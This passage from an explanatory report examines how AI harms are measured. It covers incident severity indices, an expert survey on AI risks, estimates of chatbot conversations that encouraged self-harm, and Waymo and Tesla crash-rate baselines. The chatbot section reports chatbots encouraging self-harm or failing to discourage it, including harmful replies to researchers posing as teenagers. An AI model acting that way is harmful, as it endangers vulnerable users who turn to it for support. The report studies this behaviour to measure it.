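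They first applied AIH to each kind of rating separately, using the tracker's severity levels instead of the groups. A high score now means more incidents have high severity ratings, which is closer to what a reader would expect. For direct harm, malicious content ranked first and environmental damage ranked last. For inferred harm, financial loss ranked first.

They then combined the three kinds of rating. A *Lorenz curve* shows how unequally people share one thing, such as income, and a *Lorenz zonoid* extends the idea to several things at once. For each category, Giudici and colleagues drew up a table with five rows, one for each severity level, and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each cell holds the number of incidents with that rating. They divided every cell by the average of its column and measured the distance between each pair of rows. With five rows and three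 columns, their main index is

R = (sum of the distances over all ordered pairs of rows) ÷ (2 × 3 × 5²).

If all 1,498 incidents in a category are negligible on all three counts, the first row holds 1,498 three times and the other rows hold zeros. Dividing each column by its average, 299.6, makes the first row 5, 5, 5. Its distance from each of the other four rows is √(25 + 25 + 25) = 8.66, and the distance between any two of those four is zero. Eight ordered pairs involve the first row, so R = 8 × 8.66 ÷ 150 = 0.462.

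If all 1,498 incidents were rated catastrophic, the numbers would be in the last row instead of the first, but R would still be 0.462 because it measures clustering regardless of where on the scale the ratings cluster.

| Category of harm | AIH, direct harm | Rank | R, all three combined | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
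| Privacy | 0.311 | 3 | 0.378 | 8 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 5 | 0.387 | 7 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 6 | 0.420 | 5 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Property | 0.260 | 8 | 0.450 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 9 | 0.459 | 2 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The second ranking reverses the first, except that financial harm ranks above differential treatment in both. On the study's other index, which uses volumes instead of distances, the reversal is complete.

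The reversal occurs because most incidents cause few kinds of harm, and the tracker rates unreported harms as negligible. The more incidents a category has rated negligible, the lower its AIH and the higher its R. Environmental damage scores 0.461, almost exactly what a category would score if every incident were negligible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an older page of the tracker, reported only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible.

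Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, more incidents, more people affected or more importance to society. They still suggest that the top five categories may deserve closer examination when someone sets priorities. The warning is better founded than the suggestion, because a regulator who worked down the list would start with the categories in which the tracker had recorded the least harm. However, the low ratings don't prove that AI does little environmental damage, because data centres' electricity use rarely produces a reportable incident.

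### The same anchors over five years

The survey of 272 experts applied almost the same scale to risks instead of incidents, so it could include harms that the tracker leaves out. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Experts considered only those of the 24 risks in which they had expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels to show how likely each level of harm was by late 2030. They did this for the business-as-usual scenario and for one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

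Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm.

With mitigation, the average severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level, and only five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. That chance fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power. The largest relative drop was for competition between developers, from 16.6% to 7%, which put it below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Those last two risks had not been among the five most severe under business as usual.

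*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers three explanations for the larger falls. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, they may have had existing efforts in mind, or the higher figures may have had further to fall. The survey results can't show which explanation is right. The survey also described the scenario in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined different policies.

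A record of incidents misses harms such as environmental damage and unemployment. The tracker omits job losses and records almost no environmental damage above negligible, yet experts using nearly the same anchors put both risks among the five most likely to stay catastrophic. The experts considered a five-year horizon, which lets small losses add up. They were also forecasting, whereas the tracker records what has happened, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most.

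Experts in the survey also rated how vulnerable each of seven groups was to each risk, on a separate scale from 1 to 5. They considered both the group's contact with AI and how much the harm would hurt it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically had 3 or 4, and companies that provide computing infrastructure mostly had 2. These ratings did not affect the severity scores, whereas in *AI Harmonics* the identity of the affected group determines the severity score.

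When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the order changed again. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th among their concerns but 20th by severity.

### Adding and averaging levels

Calculating an average severity of 3.49 assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is equal to the step from 4 to 5. The standard objection is that an ordinal scale defines only the order of its levels, not the distances between them. The spacing chosen can change which risk ranks as more severe. Suppose one risk is certain to do level-4 harm, while another has a 60% chance of level 3 and a 40% chance of level 5. Their averages are 4 and 3.8, so the first looks worse. But if each level is replaced by the lowest dollar loss it covers, the first has an expected loss of $100 million and the second has one of 0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $100 billion, or about $40 billion.

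In the survey's results, too, competition between developers ties with weapons and cyberattacks on average severity, but it has a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6% against 21%). If a catastrophe counts as much more than one level worse than "severe", weapons and cyberattacks rank higher.

One defense of averaging the levels is that, up to level 4, each financial threshold is a hundred times the one before, so the average is roughly an average order of magnitude. That is reasonable to report for financial losses, provided nobody mistakes it for an expected loss. It doesn't work for deaths, where level 4 starts at 100 and level 5 at a million, or for rights, which have no numerical thresholds.

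Vei and colleagues reply that their measure uses only the order of the groups, so nothing changes if someone gives the general public a severity of 10 instead of 9. This is true, although the formula replaces these numbers with evenly spaced ranks and averages the ranks. AIH can still be read in purely ordinal terms, as the chance that a group drawn from a category's annotations outranks a group drawn at random from the list of nine, with ties counting half. But the score then depends on how the list divides people into groups. Suppose one harm falls only on users, and another falls half on workers and half on vulnerable groups. Both score 0.61. If someone splits "vulnerable groups" into children and others, at ranks 7 and 8, and the annotations divide evenly between them, the first harm scores 0.55 and the second 0.575, even though nobody's injuries have changed.

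Comparing risks without averaging is safer. One risk is more severe than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level or worse, and a higher chance for at least one level. This holds however far apart the levels are. Where neither risk passes that test, a rater can report the chance of reaching a stated level, as the survey did for catastrophes. That figure doesn't depend on the spacing between levels, but it depends heavily on the threshold. According to the survey paper, small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line. The paper also compares the survey's results with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The results differ partly because a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths in one such tournament but started at one million in the survey.

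## Chatbots and self-harm: counting cases or cases per conversation

The rankings in the previous section compare incidents and risks without accounting for how many people used the AI systems involved. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) account for usage when measuring one harm, chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They estimate that US users had 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, but that their share of help-seeking conversations fell from about 60% to 33%. Both results describe what chatbots wrote. Judging whether people harmed themselves more often than they would have without a chatbot requires a different baseline.

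### A question with four parts

Mengesha and colleagues start from the same denominator problem as Santoro, who advises the project behind their paper. To separate changes in reporting, in use and in harm per use, an analyst first writes a question with four parts. For chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
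- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 and 2025

This format is based on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions in terms of the patient, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The new version has no equivalent of the comparison. In practice the baseline is the previous year, so the method can show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, but not whether their users would be better off without them.

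The risk event is a chatbot's reply, so a conversation counts whether or not the user was harmed. Each conversation counts once, whether it lasted ten minutes or went on for several months and ended in a death. Under the OECD's definitions, many of these conversations would be hazards rather than incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for each estimate in four tiers. In tier 1, an authoritative source, such as a register of crash reports, gives the number directly. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines the confidence in the result.

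The analyst then compares the two periods and assigns one of four trajectories, depending on whether exposure rose or fell and whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the question is *unclassifiable*. The labels don't show how much harm there is, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a "mitigating" harm can be large and still growing.

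### What the incident databases contain

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for relevant entries. The model found two for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all come from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and one about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The other ten entries are six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

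The method treats a database count as a lower limit on the true harm, but the figure of 10,014 is not one, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a harmful reply. Mengesha and colleagues also find it somewhat reassuring that the database counts and their main estimate both rise, but this is weak support because OpenAI's statement contributes to both.

A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and articles about general patterns left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The table compares these counts with estimates of harmful conversations. The last column divides each increase by three because the estimated number of relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million.

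| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change in count | Change per relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | × 6 | × 2 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 | × 1 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 | × 3.2 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 | × 1 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 | × 0.6 |

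Every count rises, but harm per conversation more than triples, stays the same or nearly halves, depending on which count is used. There are too few individual cases to support a trend, since one more in 2024 would change the answer. The 2025 figures may also be incomplete, because press reports and lawsuits can follow a death by months or years.

### How the estimate of four million works

No public source gives the number of harmful conversations, so the estimate is tier 2. Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to all chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

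OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 850 million users, that is almost 1.3 million people a week worldwide. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% to every chatbot and every month of 2024 and 2025, and estimated 4 million relevant conversations in the first year and 12 million in the second.

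Finally, they multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad replies. From OpenAI's published results they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The harmful conversations come to 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. Exposure thus grew by a factor of 3 and harm by a factor of 1.7. (Mengesha and colleagues write the change in the rate upside down, as 3 ÷ 1.7. The correct division, 1.7 ÷ 3, gives about 0.57.)

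The 0.15% figure is uncertain when applied this widely. OpenAI expects it to change as its methods improve, and says that small differences in measurement matter a great deal when conversations are this rare. Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI may attract more or fewer people in distress.

Yet an error in the 0.15% figure would mostly affect the totals. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, there would be twice as many relevant and harmful conversations, but the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The fall in the rate depends on the shares of bad replies, for which the evidence is weaker. They come from tests on conversations OpenAI selected because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its category of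 undesired replies is also broader than the risk event, because it includes any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

If bad replies were ten times rarer in real use than in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared the October version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the share of bad replies had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed there, the rate for 2025 would be roughly 43%, and the number of harmful conversations would have more than doubled.

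The yearly totals also don't show how the number changed from month to month. The method gives about 133,000 harmful conversations for January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 4.33 weeks × 60%) and about 126,000 for December 2025, with 243 million users and 8% bad replies. In between, the monthly number rose above 600,000 in July 2025, then fell sharply after OpenAI changed its default model. The estimated total was two thirds higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the number for the last month was slightly lower than for the first.

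### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The weights come from a simulation that assumes, with 95% confidence, that each harm estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true value and each exposure estimate is within a factor of 1.5. These factors are themselves rough guesses.

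Under those assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that the rate fell by more than 5% and about a 14% chance that it rose by more than 5%. Mengesha and colleagues take the difference, about 68%, as the total weight for the four trajectories, divide it in proportion, and assign the remainder to "unclassifiable". The rule is deliberately cautious, and a reader who mistook the resulting 58.6% for the probability that the rate fell would think the evidence weaker than the model implies.

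The model may overstate uncertainty because it draws harm and exposure independently. The harm estimate is a fraction of the exposure estimate, so errors that would cancel in the rate are counted as extra uncertainty. The model may also understate uncertainty, because a factor of 2 is a small allowance for using test results in place of real conversations.

### What a denominator can and can't do

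Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one area of AI where the denominator is largely settled, with miles recorded. Elsewhere the choice of unit is open, and he argues that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. OpenAI reports figures for both users and messages. It finds explicit signs of suicidal planning among 0.15% of weekly users, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages.

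Adam Raine's death, described earlier, shows how much the unit can matter. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A lawyer for his family says it also gave him instructions and encouragement on the night he died. Both accounts can be true, in which case a rate per reply would count over a hundred good replies and a few bad ones, while a rate per user would count one person whom the chatbot failed.

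Santoro also concedes that, in his hospital example, we can't tell from the rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision whether AI caused them. That requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents.

### Who would have harmed themselves anyway

In a rough calculation reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it first. He concluded that "we probably didn't save their lives". But 1,500 a week is also the number of deaths to expect among users if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman did not give the actual number of deaths among users, so any excess over that baseline is unknown.

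Surveys provide the expected rates for less severe outcomes. According to the US government agency SAMHSA (2026), 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide. OpenAI's 0.15% is hard to compare with these because it covers a week, not a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users showed signs of planning every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different users did each week. The survey's 1.8% for planning falls within that range, so we can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether its users are at higher risk than other people.

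A baseline also requires some idea of what users would do without the chatbot. Only 50.3% of US adults with serious thoughts of suicide received any mental health treatment in the past year, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026). For many of the rest, the alternative to a chatbot may be a friend or nobody. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving professional care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

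Of these users, 74.8% found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. Users who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to those who did not, but more harm. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% said that a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44.1% of those without active suicidal thoughts.

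Two of the findings bear on the rate per conversation. People who used AI more often for support were no more likely to report such behaviour, so the number of conversations may be a poor measure of an individual's exposure. Users whose chatbot had suggested professional help were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. If that holds more widely, a reply can meet a company's standard without changing what the user does next. However, these are correlations in a small sample, and Varadarajan and colleagues had no comparison group of people who did not use chatbots.

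Studies that do compare users with other people have mostly measured mood. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. But depression may lead people to use AI more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI.

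Randomised trials avoid that problem, and some suggest a benefit rather than a harm. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a trial in which an AI platform reduced anxiety more than group therapy or a waiting list did. That platform is not a general-purpose chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did test one, randomly assigning 185 adults to ChatGPT, a therapy chatbot or no intervention for three weeks. They measured depression, anxiety and well-being, not self-harm, and the trial was too small to measure self-harm well. At the national rate of 0.9% a year, only 0.03 suicide attempts would be expected in a group of 60 adults over three weeks.

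### Counting only teenagers

Mengesha and colleagues don't separate conversations by the user's age, although most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers. The expected rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts are much higher for teenagers. SAMHSA found that 10.3% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 and 2.9%, or 738,000, attempted it. Another 2025 survey, reported in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. If teenagers who attempted suicide used chatbots this way at the same rate, about 140,000 of them would have done so even if chatbots had no effect.

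Teenagers' own reports suggest far more harm than the incident databases contain. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 60.2% had used a chatbot. The review of adolescent mental health adds that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and that younger teenagers reported this more often. Nationally, that would be roughly 3 million people, compared with the six individual cases of all ages that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2025.

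The 14.7% figure is based on what people remember, and may include jokes, role-play or clumsy answers. Tests suggest that these recollections have some basis. Education Week (2025) describes one in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. More than half of its 1,200 replies were harmful. The researchers wrote the prompts in advance, so this result, like OpenAI's test results, is not a rate for real conversations.

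Restricting the subject to young people could also change the trajectory. The share of young people who sought a chatbot's help rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in 2025, a factor of about 1.5, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that relevant conversations tripled. Suppose that harmful conversations with young people grew by a factor of 1.7, the same as harmful conversations overall. The rate per relevant conversation would then fall, making the trajectory mitigating, but the rate per young person seeking help would rise by about 14%, making it escalating.

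National rates of suicidal behaviour don't settle the matter either. SAMHSA (2025) reported that the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who attempted suicide in the past year fell from 3.6% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2024, while chatbots were spreading. It was 2.9% in 2025. Chatbots could have contributed to the fall, had no effect, or done harm that other factors outweighed. If chatbots had increased attempts by 1% in 2025, there would have been about 7,000 more attempts, but the national rate would have risen by only about 0.03 of a percentage point.

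## Self-driving cars: which human driver to compare with

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, and US authorities have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, whereas chatbot companies publish little about how people use their products. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. Tesla has claimed that its driver-assistance system makes major collisions seven times rarer. Both figures depend on which human drivers the company chose for comparison and which crashes it counted, but Tesla's depends on those choices much more.

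### What companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The order covers Level 4 and Level 2 systems. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives itself without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, needs a human driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

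According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the triggers for reporting a crash include a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A 2025 amendment narrowed the rules. Consumer Reports criticised it for dropping Level 2 crashes in which a car had to be towed but no other trigger applied.

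For robotaxis, the order has also covered very minor events. Until the amendment, a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

The order does not require companies to report miles driven, so its data alone cannot give a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, ran into this problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and irrelevant incidents from the 2021–2024 data, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Only Waymo published its driverless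 mileage, so IIHS could not tell whether the other companies crashed more often per mile than Waymo.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The calculation has five main steps.

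1. Take crashes and mileage only from the counties where Waymo operates, only for passenger vehicles, and only on the types of road that the comparison covers. This excludes freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.93 million police-reported crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.85 crashes per million miles, but 3.29 crashed vehicles. Waymo's own records list every crash that one of its cars is in, so only the second figure is comparable.
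3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
4. Correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the reported rate is divided by 0.68. Waymo makes this correction only for the broadest injury category.
5. Match the events. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was properly parked, because police data would not count the car in either case. On both sides, an injury to anyone in the crash counts, whoever was at fault.

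Skipping the second step is an easy mistake. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles and called this comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes would have raised the human figure by more than half. The paper warns that its incidents include near misses and that its mileage covers only California.

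### Results by severity

The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The 95% intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
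| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The last line has the largest reduction. It also has the widest interval, because it rests on three crashes. The count depends on police reports, and when Waymo can't obtain one in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count may miss some serious crashes. Three additional serious crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%. However, the reduction is probably also understated in one respect, since Waymo does not correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes or airbag deployments.

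The IIHS study is a useful check because IIHS is independent and decided for itself which crashes to count. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The reduction was smaller, at 68%, for all crashes that people would normally report to the police. Part of the difference may come from the cars' expensive sensors, which can turn a light bump into a reportable amount of damage.

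The study's results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The average for all cities is therefore a poor guide to how Waymo would do in a new one.

### Other human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right baseline for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average driver. Someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi or drive a new car while sober needs a different baseline.

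Insurance claims provide some evidence about new cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. The newer cars therefore had about 20% fewer claims than average (1 − 8 ÷ 10). The table applies that 20% to injury crashes, which is only a rough guide because claims are not the same as crashes. The table also recomputes the IIHS result, for which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates.

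| What is compared | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Injury crashes, newer cars (estimate) | 3.02 | 0.67 | 78% |
| Injury crashes, no correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Police-reportable crashes, same cities | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% |
| Police-reportable crashes, national average | 3.29 | 1.28 | 61% |
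| The same, wrongly counting crashes instead of vehicles | 1.85 | 1.28 | 31% |

Waymo does better than human drivers in every comparison, but the size of its advantage depends more on the choice of city than on the age of the car. In San Francisco, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 6.71 for local drivers, a 90% reduction. Compared with Phoenix drivers, who have 1.95, the same Waymo rate would be only a 66% reduction.

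Nobody has published a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulations, but calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. To match Waymo, these drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver.

Professional drivers are another missing baseline. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxis would be useful but says no public data would support one.

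Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so their rides add car miles rather than replace them. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, but the threshold is higher. With an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles (1 ÷ 0.18) for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

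### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's figures compare people driving with FSD to people driving without it. In November 2025, Tesla reported one major collision every 5.1 million miles with FSD, against a US average of one every 698,781 miles (Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025). These figures differ by a factor of about seven, though Tesla's leaders have also claimed a factor of ten.

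Tesla counts a collision as *major* if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. Its US average comes from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Many cars are towed even though no airbag fired, so the US average includes milder crashes than Tesla's own figure, which makes Teslas look safer by comparison. Two senators pointed out in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead. Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, puts the exaggeration at a factor of three.

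The second complaint is about vehicle age. The average US car is over 12 years old and lacks many newer safety features. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters in an article carried by Carrier Management (2026). The senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds.

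Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it defends the method on its website. It considers the towing data the closest federal match for the severity of its major collisions, and says it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid introducing bias. It also notes that many human crashes go unreported, which would make the US average look too safe. Tesla considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid.

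That comparison gives a much smaller advantage. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval of FSD, lists collisions and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles.

| Baseline | Major collisions per million miles | Ratio to FSD |
|---|---|---|
| US average, from towing data | 1.43 | 7.2 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 1.18 | 5.9 |
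| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| The same, on FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | 2.0 |

The last line adjusts for road type. Highways, which have fewer collisions per mile, made up 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of manual miles. If manual drivers had driven FSD's miles on each type of road at their usual collision rates, they would have had about 257 major collisions on highways, 92 on arterial roads, 321 on urban collector roads and 82 on local roads. The total is 752, roughly twice FSD's 382.

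The remaining twofold difference is too large to be chance, but FSD may not be the cause. Tesla acknowledges in the filing that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that people tend to use FSD on easier stretches, that those who pay for it may be safer drivers, and that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

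Crash data for Tesla's older cars suggest that the US average is a poor baseline for Teslas, even those driven without FSD. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that in February 2026, manually driven Teslas without active safety features had one major collision every 855,000 miles, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the US average. By Tesla's method, these cars are about 1.3 times as safe as the average car. FSD can't explain that gap, but different drivers, different roads or the milder crashes in the towing data could.

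### Counts, rates and severity

Raw crash counts exaggerate how much worse human drivers are, because humans drive far more miles. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles in Waymo's four cities, compared with 64 for driverless Waymos. Per mile, the human rate is about three times as high. Raw counts also rank Waymo worst among companies, although it may well have the lowest crash rate. Similarly, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of Level 2 crash reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

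Whether Waymo or Tesla shows the larger improvement over human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla claims a crash rate seven times lower than its human baseline, while Waymo's is 5.5 times lower for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. But Tesla counts only airbags in its own cars. On that definition, Waymo has 0.05 crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 1.06, a factor of 22. The two companies' figures are still not directly comparable, because a human supervises Tesla's FSD and the companies use different human baselines.

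The ranking of Waymo's own cities also depends on crash severity and the human benchmark. Los Angeles has the highest rate of injury crashes, at 0.86 per million miles, but no serious crashes. San Francisco has a lower injury rate but two of the three serious crashes. Atlanta's injury rate is almost as high as that of Los Angeles, but it is 87% below the local human benchmark, compared with 65% below in Los Angeles.

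### Why deaths need more miles

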